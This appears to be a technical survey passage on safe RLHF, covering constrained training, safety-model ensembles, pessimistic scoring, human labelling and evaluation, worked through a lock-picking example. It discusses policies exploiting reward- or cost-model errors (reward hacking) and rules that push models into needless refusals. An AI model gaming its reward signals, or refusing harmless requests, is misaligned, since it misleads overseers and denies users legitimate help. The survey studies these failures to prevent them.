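For the even mix of B and C, the standard deviation is 0.20. With 100 held-out prompts and a 10% tolerance for error, t is 1.29, so the bound is the average of 0.30 plus a margin of 0.026, or 0.326, and the policy fails. A policy that writes B 40% of the time has a bound of about 0.285 and passes. With 4,000 prompts, the margin shrinks to 0.004, and a policy that writes B 48% of the time would pass. More test data makes the estimate of the average more reliable, but the limit still applies to the average.

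The guarantee covers sampling error but not errors in the cost model, and it assumes that users' prompts will resemble the held-out ones. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model only on comparisons, without safety labels, so its zero point is arbitrary. The test can therefore show with 90% confidence that the mean cost is below zero without showing that typical responses are safe.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 10% tolerance, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. This fits the theory, although 30 clean trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with five limits, once for each limit and method:

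| Limit on mean cost | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Met | Met |
| −4 | Met | Met |
| −7 | Met | Met |
| −9 | Broken | Met |
| −12 | Broken | Met |

GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response as more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29. For helpfulness, it rated HC-RLHF's response higher in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. The harmlessness gap is small enough that chance could explain it.

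### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the changing multiplier. Their policy maximises

mean helpfulness − λ × max(0, mean cost − limit),

with λ fixed throughout. They prove that if helpfulness never exceeds R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy breaks the limit by at most ε. With helpfulness scores from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, λ would have to be 20. The proof relies on mean helpfulness not being negative. If it can be as low as −R, λ has to be twice as large.

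The formula resembles Peng and colleagues', but it takes the mean before applying the maximum, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones. If the policy can write only B and C and the limit is 0.30, writing each half the time is the best policy for any λ above 0.5. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the objective enforces safety on average and not for each response.

Their guarantee doesn't cover sampling error or errors in the cost model. It applies to a policy that maximises the formula exactly, with known means, and training may not find that policy. In their tests with λ at 30, all the responses fell within the safe region, but many lost much of their helpfulness score. A larger penalty wouldn't make an exact solution less helpful once the limit was met, so the loss probably comes from noisy training updates.

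The paper gives a stronger result for best-of-n sampling, where the developer can apply the penalty to each candidate. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is at least R/ε, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. In the lock example, C is chosen once λ exceeds 1. This limits the harm of individual responses, but only as measured by the learned cost.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. They argue that Safe RLHF's comparisons can outweigh its labels, because five responses give ten comparisons but only five labels. In their worked example, this imbalance raises the cost of a safe response to 0.1, just on the unsafe side. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, each comparison comes with two labels, and the same calculation then gives −0.45, which is safe.

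The paper's measurements are more convincing than this argument. On 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy, the new classifier passed 786, and human reviewers agreed that 714 of these were safe. Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94, of which 86 were safe, so it flagged at least 628 safe responses, including a harmless reply about lock-picking in a novel. However, the new classifier also passed 72 unsafe responses, compared with the cost model's eight, and the theorem leaves out this kind of error.

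In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new method's responses beat Safe RLHF's by 677 to 455 on harmlessness and by 602 to 503 on helpfulness, with the rest tied. The new method differs from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its penalty, so these results don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

### Limiting the worst responses

A method called RAD limits the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new policy with the starting policy at each quantile. The 0.9 quantile of harm, for instance, is the level that 90% of a policy's responses don't exceed. They want the new policy's harm to be no higher at any quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Since this is hard to train for directly, they instead require that

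average over quantiles of max(0, starting policy's harm − new policy's harm) ≥ κ,

where κ is the improvement the developer wants. The developer can also give some quantiles more weight than others.

Suppose the starting policy always writes B, and κ is 0.20. With equal weights, a policy that writes B half the time and C half the time meets the requirement, just as it met the average limit of 0.30. If all the weight is on the worst tenth of responses, their mean harm has to fall from 0.50 to 0.30, so the policy can write B at most 5% of the time.

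The weights also matter because the formula leaves out quantiles where the new policy is worse. A policy that writes C 90% of the time and A 10% of the time scores 0.36 with equal weights, well above 0.20, even though one answer in ten is now more dangerous than anything the starting policy wrote. With all the weight on the worst tenth, it scores zero and fails. The weighted average of harm is therefore guaranteed to fall by κ only if the new policy isn't worse at any quantile that carries weight. Chittepu and colleagues say that where the new policy is worse, the difference usually shrinks towards zero by the end of training.

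The guarantee applies to the true distribution of learned costs, so it doesn't cover errors in the cost model. Unlike HC-RLHF, RAD also has no held-out test to allow for sampling error. The limit is relative, so a policy can improve on a very unsafe starting point by κ and still be unsafe.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with seven weightings and three random seeds each. The cost model used in training judged which responses were safe, and GPT-4o-mini separately compared responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts that wasn't in the training data:

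| Training | Responses judged safe | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Equal weights did not improve on Safe RLHF, so the benefit seems to come from emphasising the worst responses. Focusing only on the worst tenth lowered helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF, while exponential weights kept it about the same. The HarmBench differences are small, and for the worst-tenth version they are within the variation between seeds.

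None of these methods will detect an error that the cost model makes across a whole class of responses. If the model scored C's harm at 0.10 when the true value was 0.60, a policy that always wrote C would still meet an average limit of 0.30, pass the held-out test and do well at every quantile. An ensemble of cost models would help only if some of its members gave C a higher harm score.

### When a limit is better than a formula

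A limit makes most sense when the developer can state it in meaningful units. If the harm score is a calibrated probability, an average of 0.02 means about 2% of responses are harmful, and the developer can decide whether that is acceptable. A limit of −3 on a raw score is much harder to interpret. Limits also suit projects where the reward models change between training rounds, because the multiplier adjusts to the new scale.

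A formula is better when the trade-off has to hold for each response, since a limit on average harm can't ensure that. The product of the two scores, for example, ranks C above B in every case and needs no limit. The developer can also reduce the averaging problem by setting separate limits for different kinds of prompt, each with its own multiplier, so that harmless answers about cooking can't offset dangerous answers about weapons.

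The limit has to be achievable. In the lock example, no response has a harm below 0.02, so with a limit of 0.01 the multiplier would rise without end. Once it passed 7.5, the policy would score highest by refusing. If the multiplier keeps climbing, the developer should pause training and check whether the limit is too strict or the cost model is flagging harmless answers.

Safe RLHF needs several settings besides the limit, including the multiplier's starting value and step size. Dai and colleagues changed all three between rounds, tightening the limit from 0 to −3 and quadrupling the step size. HC-RLHF also needs held-out prompts and may end with no usable policy. Tuning takes much less computation for best-of-n sampling. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, sample responses to a small set of prompts and find the multiplier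 by binary search, which works because mean cost never rises as the multiplier increases. Their calculation assumes a policy that samples in proportion to exp(reward/β), whereas best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring response. At a multiplier just above 0.5, best-of-n would choose C over B every time instead of mixing them. The developer should therefore measure the mean cost of the responses it selects.

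Training can also be unstable, because the policy and the multiplier keep reacting to each other. In the lock example, a policy that switched fully to C would have a harm of 0.10, which would push the multiplier below 0.5 and send the policy back to B. Harm could average 0.30 over the run while the final policy wrote only B. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard methods generally guarantee only that the average over training approaches the solution, while developers deploy the last version. In a simple example of theirs, the updates spiral outwards and, with a step size of 0.1, can end up 64% further from the solution after 100 steps than they started.

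To fix this, they predict the next state of the policy and the multiplier, and base each update on the prediction. They prove that the last version then converges to the solution if the policy can take any form, and to somewhere near it if the policy is a neural network. A KL penalty and smaller multiplier steps should also reduce the swings. With any of these methods, saving several versions during training and testing each against the limit on new prompts is safer than assuming that the last one meets it.

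## Choosing what to do where the safety models disagree

Response B in the lock example is very helpful (0.90) but possibly unsafe, so the developer needs a rule for trading helpfulness against safety. Its safety scores are 0.10, 0.55 and 0.85, so the developer also has to decide how far to trust the safety models. The simplest way to handle both is to turn the safety scores into one pessimistic score, then apply a rule that combines it with the helpfulness score.

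### Pessimistic safety scores in the earlier rules

With Meta's switch, the result depends on how pessimistic the safety score is. On an untagged prompt, B wins with the mean safety score, and C, the general overview, wins with the minimum. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives B a score of 0.19, which is above the cutoff of 0.15, so B still wins. C wins only if the developer subtracts more than about 1.14 standard deviations. That figure assumes the developer divides by the number of ensemble members when calculating the standard deviation. If the developer divides by one less, subtracting one standard deviation is enough for C to win.

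With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, using the minimum safety score makes A, the fully detailed answer, win instead of B. Subtracting more than 0.82 standard deviations from the mean safety score has the same effect. Rejecting responses with a very low mean safety score before adding the helpfulness and safety scores would prevent A from winning. With equal weights, or with the product of the two scores, C still wins when the developer subtracts one standard deviation.

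When average harm is limited, pessimism reduces how often the policy can write disputed answers. With harm defined as 1 minus safety, a policy could meet a limit of 0.30 by writing B and C equally often. Adding one standard deviation of the safety models' scores raises B's harm from 0.50 to 0.81 and C's from 0.10 to 0.12, so the policy could write B at most 27% of the time. This margin allows for disagreement among the safety models, whereas HC-RLHF, by Chittepu and colleagues, uses a margin that allows for chance variation in the sample of responses.

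The developer can also apply the rule to each safety model separately and average the rewards. With the switch, B earns 0.10 from the model that scores it 0.10 and 0.90 from each of the others, for an average of 0.63. C earns 0.70 and wins, although B would have won if the developer had averaged the safety scores first. One flag lowers the average reward more with three models than with five. If four of five models had passed B, it would have earned 0.74 and won.

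### A harmless answer with the same lowest score

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a burglar picks a lock. Response E describes the rain, the burglar's nerves and the final click, but no technique. Its helpfulness score is 0.88, and its safety scores are 0.10, 0.95 and 0.95. The first safety score is low because of the scene's subject. E's minimum safety score is the same as B's, so a developer who goes by the minimum rejects a harmless scene along with a doubtful explanation.

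Safety models disagree like this in practice. Pandit and colleagues list two responses labelled safe that one cost model scored 0.80 and 0.70 for harm and another scored 0.05 and 0.35. They blame training on comparisons, which forces a model to give the less safe of two responses a higher cost even when both are harmless.

The alternative to E may be a refusal. If a refusal has the same scores as D in the lock example, the rewards are:

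| Rule | Mean safety: E / refusal | Mean − 1 standard deviation: E / refusal | Minimum: E / refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.77 / 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| Product | 0.59 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| Switch, untagged prompt | 0.88 / 0.10 | 0.88 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

With the minimum, training would favour the refusal under two of these rules and favour neither response under the third. Averaging the switch's rewards over the safety models would give E a reward of 0.62, well above the refusal's.

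The minimum also produces more false alarms as the ensemble grows. Consider five safety models that each flag a harmless response 5% of the time, and a subtle type of dangerous response that each flags 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the number of flags needed for rejection has these effects:

| Flags needed | Dangerous responses rejected | Harmless responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
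| One, as with the minimum | 67% | 23% |
| Two | 26% | 2.3% |
| Three, as with the median | 6% | 0.1% |

In this example, a single flag is weak evidence because it only doubles the odds of danger: exactly one model flags 41% of the dangerous responses and 20% of the harmless ones. If one response in 100 is dangerous in this way, about two in 100 responses with a single flag are. Rejecting them all makes sense only if letting one dangerous response through is at least 49 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one. That may be true for advice on building weapons, but it is hard to believe for advice on door locks. The developer can therefore use the minimum score for the most serious kinds of harm and require two flags for the rest.

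### Whether to be pessimistic about helpfulness too

A developer could apply the same caution to the helpfulness ensemble, since a policy can exploit errors in either score. But pessimism about both scores makes over-refusal more likely, because helpfulness models may well disagree about an unusual answer but can easily agree that a bare refusal is unhelpful. If E's helpfulness scores were 0.98, 0.95 and 0.71, using the minimum instead of the mean would lower its helpfulness from 0.88 to 0.71. With equal weights and one standard deviation subtracted from safety, E's reward would fall from 0.57 to 0.49, below the refusal's.

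There is some evidence that pessimism helps with general preferences. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) splits a preference dataset into separate parts and trains one policy on each, using a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a reward model. The combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any member gives it, after a correction for each member's baseline.

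For example, suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the corrections are zero. Averaging would favour the first and third responses, at 0.35 each. Taking the lowest probability for each response gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the middle response is favoured. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over ordinary DPO with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and good results with one of 34 billion. They didn't separate helpfulness from safety, so their results don't show whether using the lowest probabilities leads to more refusals.

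The mean remains a reasonable default for helpfulness, but if the helpfulness score keeps rising in training while people's ratings fall, the developer has reason to be more cautious about helpfulness as well.

### A decision table

A single reward formula can't reliably tell B from E, because they differ in their text. But the developer can do more than assign a high or low reward. The table below covers highly helpful responses. Mean safety counts as high above 0.8 and low below 0.3, and the ensemble members count as split when the standard deviation of their scores is above 0.15. These cutoffs are illustrative and would need testing on labelled responses.

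| Mean safety | Members | In training | When answering a user | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Agree (C) | Reward | Send | Good for ordinary safety training, which mostly uses one safety model |
| High | Split | Reward with less weight; label a sample | Prefer a candidate with no flags | Indirect, from work on uncertain rewards |
| Middling | Agree | Reward a safer partial answer more | Steer to a safer partial answer | Good for safe-completions as a whole, but without an ensemble |
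| Middling | Split (B and E) | Drop for now; send to people for labels | Choose a safer candidate | Mixed for dropping, weak for choosing labels by disagreement |
| Low | Agree (A) | Penalise | Reject | Good for ordinary safety training, which mostly uses one safety model |
| Low | Split | Penalise; label a sample if the request looks innocent | Reject or steer | None for this combination |

This table combines separate findings, and nobody has tested it as a whole. No published experiment appears to have used an ensemble of safety models in a joint rule and measured both harmful answers and over-refusal. *RewardUQ* surveys how researchers use uncertainty in reward models, for example to penalise or filter out uncertain rewards and to choose which comparisons to label. It mentions safety-constrained alignment only as a future application.

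When the ensemble members agree on a middling score, more labels may not help, because annotators may be divided. The developer needs a clearer standard for what counts as harmful. Until it has one, a safer partial answer, such as advice on fitting a better lock, avoids the dispute. The safety models should score that answer too.

If four safety models score a response 0.95 and a fifth scores it 0.30, the mean is still high, at 0.82. The low score may be a false alarm or the only warning of a danger that the other models miss. Four scores of 0.05 and one of 0.70 are usually a reason to penalise the response. But if the request is innocent, the high score may be the only sign that the other models share a bias against the subject.

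### Dropping or down-weighting disputed responses

Dropping a response from training is milder than penalising it. If the policy writes several versions of E and several refusals, using the minimum score can rank the refusals higher, and training then makes refusals more common. If the developer drops every version of E, only the refusals remain, and their scores are nearly equal. If the scores use a fixed scale, training on that prompt then changes the policy very little. But dropping B also does little to make B less common, so this option suits a policy that is already fairly safe.

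A developer can instead keep the response and reduce its influence. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this for GRPO, the training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Their reward model predicts a range for each score, and they convert the width of the range into a noise variance. They subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the signal variance, which reflects real differences in quality. The strength of the update is then

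signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) × (score − group mean) / signal standard deviation.

When a response's noise variance equals the signal variance, the first factor halves the response's influence. The variance among an ensemble's members could serve as the noise variance, although the researchers designed their method to avoid the extra resources an ensemble requires.

The paper's example shows a weakness in the formula. A user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8, a long, repetitive one scores 20, and the group of four answers averages 9. Ordinary GRPO slightly discourages the good answer (−0.15) and strongly encourages the long one (1.66). If the noise variance were 100 for the long answer and 1 for the others, the new formula would cut the long answer's figure to about 0.40. But it would also lower the good answer's figure to −0.22, because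 it still uses the ordinary group mean, which the long answer has inflated. Dropping the long answer would lower the mean to 5.3, and training would then encourage the good one.

If B really is dangerous and its reward is below the group's average, down-weighting it also makes training discourage it less. This is a reason to use down-weighting mainly where mean safety is high.

Pan and colleagues tested how well several methods identify reliable predictions, including on labels for the severity of harm. Each method predicted the scores and picked the half of the responses it was most certain about. An ensemble's mean squared error on its chosen half was 0.110, compared with 0.173 for a model without uncertainty estimates on random halves. Their own method reached 0.013. A method can lower its error by choosing easier responses or by making better predictions, and these figures don't separate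 the two. The abstract also reports better alignment, but the experiments don't include training a policy, and the paper leaves broader tests of that to future work.

Other researchers filter the comparisons that train the reward model. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) dropped pairs where an existing reward model contradicted the human label. With a weak KL penalty, the policy then reached higher gold scores, but with a penalty of 0.1 the filtering made little difference. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) filters noisy pairs during training, drawing on methods in which two models select data for each other. If the existing model wrongly prefers refusals, such filtering risks removing the safety labels that could correct that error.

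*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests keeping disputed examples for later. In the study, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each example six times, at three levels of randomness. Removing the hard examples improved training, but reinforcement learning on only the 61 examples where the model's answers disagreed did about as well as supervised training on the full dataset. The disagreement was among one model's answers rather than among members of an ensemble, but the result suggests that disputed examples can be valuable once their correct labels are known. A developer could therefore keep B and E out of the policy's training for now, and use them to train the safety models after people have labelled them.

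### Which responses to send to people

Gleave and Irving estimate that labeling 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person over four years of full-time work. Active learning is meant to reduce this work by choosing the most informative examples to label. With an ensemble, the usual choice is the comparison on which the members' predictions vary most. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls this the most common method based on uncertainty.

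One option is to have people label the comparisons on which the models disagree most. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used this method to train simulated robots and Atari players from human preferences, and Gleave and Irving report that it made better use of labels in about three quarters of those tasks. But when Gleave and Irving tried it on summaries written by language models, it did no better than choosing comparisons at random.

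In that test, the program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and asked for the human label on the one that seemed most informative. Gleave and Irving tried three ways of choosing it. The first took the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 50-50, and the second took the one with the greatest variance among ensemble members. The third picked a member at random and chose by the highest reward it predicted. None did significantly better than random choice over five training runs.

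The researchers suggest that choosing the closest comparisons failed because people often disagree about them, so each label is partly chance. Choosing by variance among ensemble members should avoid this problem, but that variance only weakly predicted the ensemble's errors. The results may also understate the benefit of active learning, because the experiment could only choose from existing pairs of summaries. A developer who generated new pairs might find more informative ones.

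More recent results are also mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active with random selection while training four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on tasks that included harmlessness and helpfulness. The active method chose prompts where the policy's answers were most uncertain, then chose pairs of answers with a large gap in implied reward. It barely raised the trained policy's win rate over random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

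Active selection seemed to prevent some failed runs. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with a safety-specific judge, random selection lowered its average score on general ability tests by 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90 between runs. With active selection, the average hardly changed (+0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.36). The differences were much smaller for the stronger Llama and Qwen models. They didn't use disagreement within an ensemble, so their study doesn't test that method directly.

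*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a more positive result. Reward models trained on comparisons chosen by its method picked better responses out of eight than those trained with other selection methods, as judged by two larger reward models. The size of the gain varied with the method it was compared against. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the spread among reward heads on a frozen language model to guide data collection, so it depends on how much such heads can differ. A small trial in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* selected training data by disagreement, but its three training runs were too few to show a benefit or rule one out.

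These studies mostly test whether active selection produces a better model overall. A developer who sends B and E to people for labeling also wants to know whether those two responses are safe, and the labels help answer that even if they improve the safety models little. Disagreement is therefore a sensible way to choose individual responses for review, but there is little evidence that it is an efficient way to collect a whole training set.

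The developer should also label a random sample, because the models don't disagree when they all make the same error. For example, if 5,000 of 100,000 responses are disputed, labelling 2,500 of those and 2,500 chosen at random would take about 420 hours at five minutes each. *RLTHF* (2025) finds mistakes another way. It has a language model label the data, trains a reward model on those labels, and uses the distribution of rewards to find samples that the language model probably mislabelled, which people then label.

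### Choosing among candidates when answering

When the system is answering a user, it can't wait for labels, but it can sample several responses. In a simple procedure, it discards any candidate that at least one safety model scores below the cutoff, then sends the most helpful one left. For the lock question, it discards A and B and sends C. If nothing passes, the system can write a safer partial answer and score that. False alarms matter less here than in training because another draft may pass. They still matter when a safety model penalizes the subject itself, because it may flag every draft of the novelist's scene.

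The best evidence for pessimism in best-of-n sampling comes from tasks with correct answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use one reward model and a smaller network that learns to predict its internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. They trained it on answers to school maths problems and then tested it on those and on other tasks, with up to 512 samples from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

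| Task | Reward model: best / at 512 | Reward minus error: best / at 512 | Error alone: best / at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| Harder maths | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| General reasoning | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The penalty on unusual responses greatly reduced the damage from taking more samples, but on the two less familiar tasks, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked best. Favouring typical responses could be dangerous as a safety rule, because if the policy usually complies with a certain harmful request, the penalty would favour a harmful answer over a refusal. Disagreement among safety models is at least a signal about safety, whereas typicality only reflects what the policy usually does.

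LARA, the best-of-n method by Chittepu and colleagues, comes closer to a joint rule for safety and helpfulness. It scores responses with the same reward as Safe RLHF but fixes the multiplier λ in advance. The researchers calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To allow for differences between these prompts and users' prompts, they resampled the calibration set 10,000 times, recalculated λ each time and used the 97.5th percentile. They describe this as a practical safeguard and offer no proof that it works. It adds caution to the scoring of every response, whereas an ensemble could add caution only where the safety models disagree.

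Their results show how much a small margin can matter. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 20 samples, the average cost was about −3.5 without a penalty. The required λ then rose steeply as the limit became stricter:

| Limit on average cost | λ |
|---|---|
| −3.75 | 0.27 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 |
| −5.00 | Impossible |

Adding an uncertainty penalty of 0.5 to every cost would have the same effect as tightening the limit by 0.5. A limit of −4.5, which the system could barely meet, would become impossible. A developer who adds a penalty for disagreement therefore has to recalibrate λ and check that the limit is still achievable. The researchers also advise using at least as many samples per answer as in calibration, because with fewer samples λ will be too strict.

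In tests on 1,024 prompts, separate reward and cost models rated LARA's balance of helpfulness and safety the best among methods that don't retrain the policy. Safe RLHF, which does retrain it, scored better. When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses, however, changing λ made little difference. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was mostly rating overall quality, and they prefer the reward and cost models as judges. But those models come from the same research group as the data used to train LARA's own models, so they may share some of that data's errors. Human ratings would better settle which judge was right.

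## Checking that the rule works

Testing an ensemble takes far less computation than training a policy against it, so the developer should test the ensemble first. If its members are often wrong when they agree, no rule for combining their scores will correct those errors.

### Whether the ensemble's confidence is justified

*RewardUQ* puts an interval around each response's mean score, for example two standard deviations either side. A prediction about a pair of responses is confident if their intervals don't overlap, and true if the response that people preferred has the higher mean. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs where the prediction is confident and true, and the confident-false rate is the share where it is confident and false. The developer has to remove the members' offsets before computing the intervals, because offsets widen them and make most predictions look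 unconfident.

Suppose a developer tests a safety ensemble on 1,000 held-out pairs, 200 of them from prompts on dangerous subjects:

| Prompts | Confident, true | Unconfident, true | Confident, false | Unconfident, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 480 | 200 | 24 | 96 |
| Dangerous subjects | 90 | 60 | 24 | 26 |
| All | 570 | 260 | 48 | 122 |

The confident-false rate is 4.8% overall but 12% on prompts about dangerous subjects. When the ensemble is confident about those prompts, it is wrong 21% of the time, compared with 5% on ordinary prompts. *RewardUQ* calculates its rates within each category of a benchmark, including safety, and then averages them, so the developer should read the safety figures before averaging. Splitting the 24 confident errors by direction also helps, since some may favour a dangerous answer and others a needless refusal.

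To rank methods, *RewardUQ* combines the counts into one score:

CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT),

where CT and CF are the confident-true and confident-false counts, T and F are all true and all false predictions, and α sets how much accuracy matters. In one of the paper's examples, one model has 40 confident predictions among 100 true ones and 2 among 10 false ones. Another has 70 and 5. With α at 0, both score 0.2. With α at 0.2, the value the researchers used, the scores are 0.33 and 0.52, so the second model ranks higher despite making more than twice as many confident errors. For safety, it is better to compare the confident-false rates directly.

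Calibration is a separate check on whether predicted probabilities match how often the predictions are right. For the 200 pairs on dangerous subjects, the results might be:

| Average predicted chance of being right | Pairs | Right | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 95% | 80 | 69 | 86% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual rates, weighted by the number of pairs. Here it is 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.0875 = 0.05. That would just meet the limit *RewardUQ* used when choosing training settings, even though the most certain predictions are wrong 14% of the time instead of the predicted 5%.

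The paper also checks the upper and lower limits on each probability, counting an error only when the actual rate falls outside them. An ensemble can pass this check by setting the limits very far apart, so a low error means little unless the confident-true rate is also reasonably high.

Good results on held-out pairs may not hold under optimisation, which produces responses unlike those pairs. The developer should repeat the checks on responses that the ensemble picked from a large sample, and have people label those responses.

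### Evidence from outside the ensemble

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab recommend checking for shared errors by plotting disagreement against error, with error measured by an independent source. Shared errors appear as responses with low disagreement and high error. For safety, a simple version is to have people review 300 responses that every member approved. If all 300 are safe, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such responses are harmful. If nine are harmful, the rate is probably near 3%.

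Using a stronger judge model instead of people is cheaper, but the judge's errors can look like the ensemble's. Suppose a response's true safety is 0.5 and four members score it 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so their mean is exactly right. If the judge scores the response −0.5, all four members appear to overrate it by about 1 point, as if they shared an error. The judge's error doesn't change how much the members disagree, because the comparison subtracts the same number from every score.

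A second judge with independent errors solves this problem. Let e be the error in the ensemble's mean, and a₁ and a₂ the errors of the two judges, which the paper calls anchors. The developer measures the ensemble's error against each judge and multiplies the results:

(e − a₁)(e − a₂) = e² − e·a₁ − e·a₂ + a₁·a₂.

If the three errors are independent and average zero, the last three terms also average zero. What remains is the average of e², which is the variance of the ensemble's error. Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in a simulation where the true variance was 0.625:

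| Variance of each judge's error | Estimate with one judge | Estimate with two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

Real judges may not be independent. If both judges overrate polite refusals and the ensemble doesn't, the a₁·a₂ term makes the ensemble look worse than it is. If the ensemble overrates them too, the errors cancel and the check doesn't reveal the problem.

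Judges from different model families can also disagree. Researchers compared a reward model built on Llama with one built on Mistral and found that the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They recommend using anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge. Safety can rarely be checked exactly, so careful human labels are the closest substitute.

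Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a certificate, which is a guaranteed limit on how far the ensemble overrates the response it selects. They tested it on maths problems, with a check of the final answer as one anchor and a reward model as the other. With scores between 0 and 1, their upper limit on the variance is

estimate + 4 × √(log(1/0.025) / (2 × number of pairs)),

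where each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt. With 80 pairs, the second term is 0.61, while the median estimate was only 0.017. The resulting limit on overrating was the largest error the score range allows in all 855 combinations of ensemble, combining rule and number of candidates. The certificate was valid but uninformative.

The second term shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. Even then, the guarantee for the best of 32 responses wouldn't be useful. The formula for overrating has another term, which allows for rare large errors and doesn't depend on the number of pairs. With 32 candidates, this term is 4.8, more than twice the largest possible error of 2. A tighter formula in the paper's appendix gives about 3, which is still too high. For now, the two-anchor method is useful for estimating shared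 error, and reviewing unanimous approvals is a more practical way to find dangerous cases.

### Results by the user's apparent intent

Once the policy is trained, the developer needs to test its responses as well as the reward models. In OpenAI's safe-completions evaluation, Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model sort prompts into three groups: benign, dual-use (where the intent is unclear) and malicious. The lock question would be dual-use. This model saw only the prompts, so a policy's responses couldn't affect the grouping. The sorting model tended to be cautious and called some arguably dual-use prompts malicious, so some refusals in the malicious group may have been unnecessary.

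The researchers graded each response as safe or unsafe, and averaged helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, over the safe responses only. This keeps dangerous answers from earning credit for being useful, but it can make a policy look more helpful when it becomes less safe. Suppose three policies each answer 100 dual-use prompts. All three give safe, complete answers to 60 of them, which score 4, and differ on the other 40:

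| Response to the other 40 prompts | Safe | Mean helpfulness of safe responses | Safe and scoring at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal, scoring 1 | 100% | 2.8 | 60% |
| Dangerous answer | 60% | 4.0 | 60% |
| Safe alternative, scoring 3 | 100% | 3.6 | 100% |

Replacing the refusals with dangerous answers raises mean helpfulness from 2.8 to 4.0, because 40 low scores drop out of the average. The policy that offers safe alternatives is the best, yet its mean is lower than that of the policy that gives dangerous answers. The developer should therefore report the share of all responses that are safe, and the share that are both safe and useful, alongside the mean. This effect is unlikely to explain the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts in OpenAI's controlled comparison, since the two models were about equally safe there.

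Severity figures can mislead in a similar way. Yuan and colleagues graded the harm in unsafe responses from negligible to high, according to how bad it could be and how likely it was. Suppose a policy gives 10 unsafe responses, 4 of them severe. If it then gives 10 more that are minor, the severe share of unsafe responses falls from 40% to 20%, although the policy has become less safe. Reporting severe responses as a share of all responses, safe and unsafe, avoids this.

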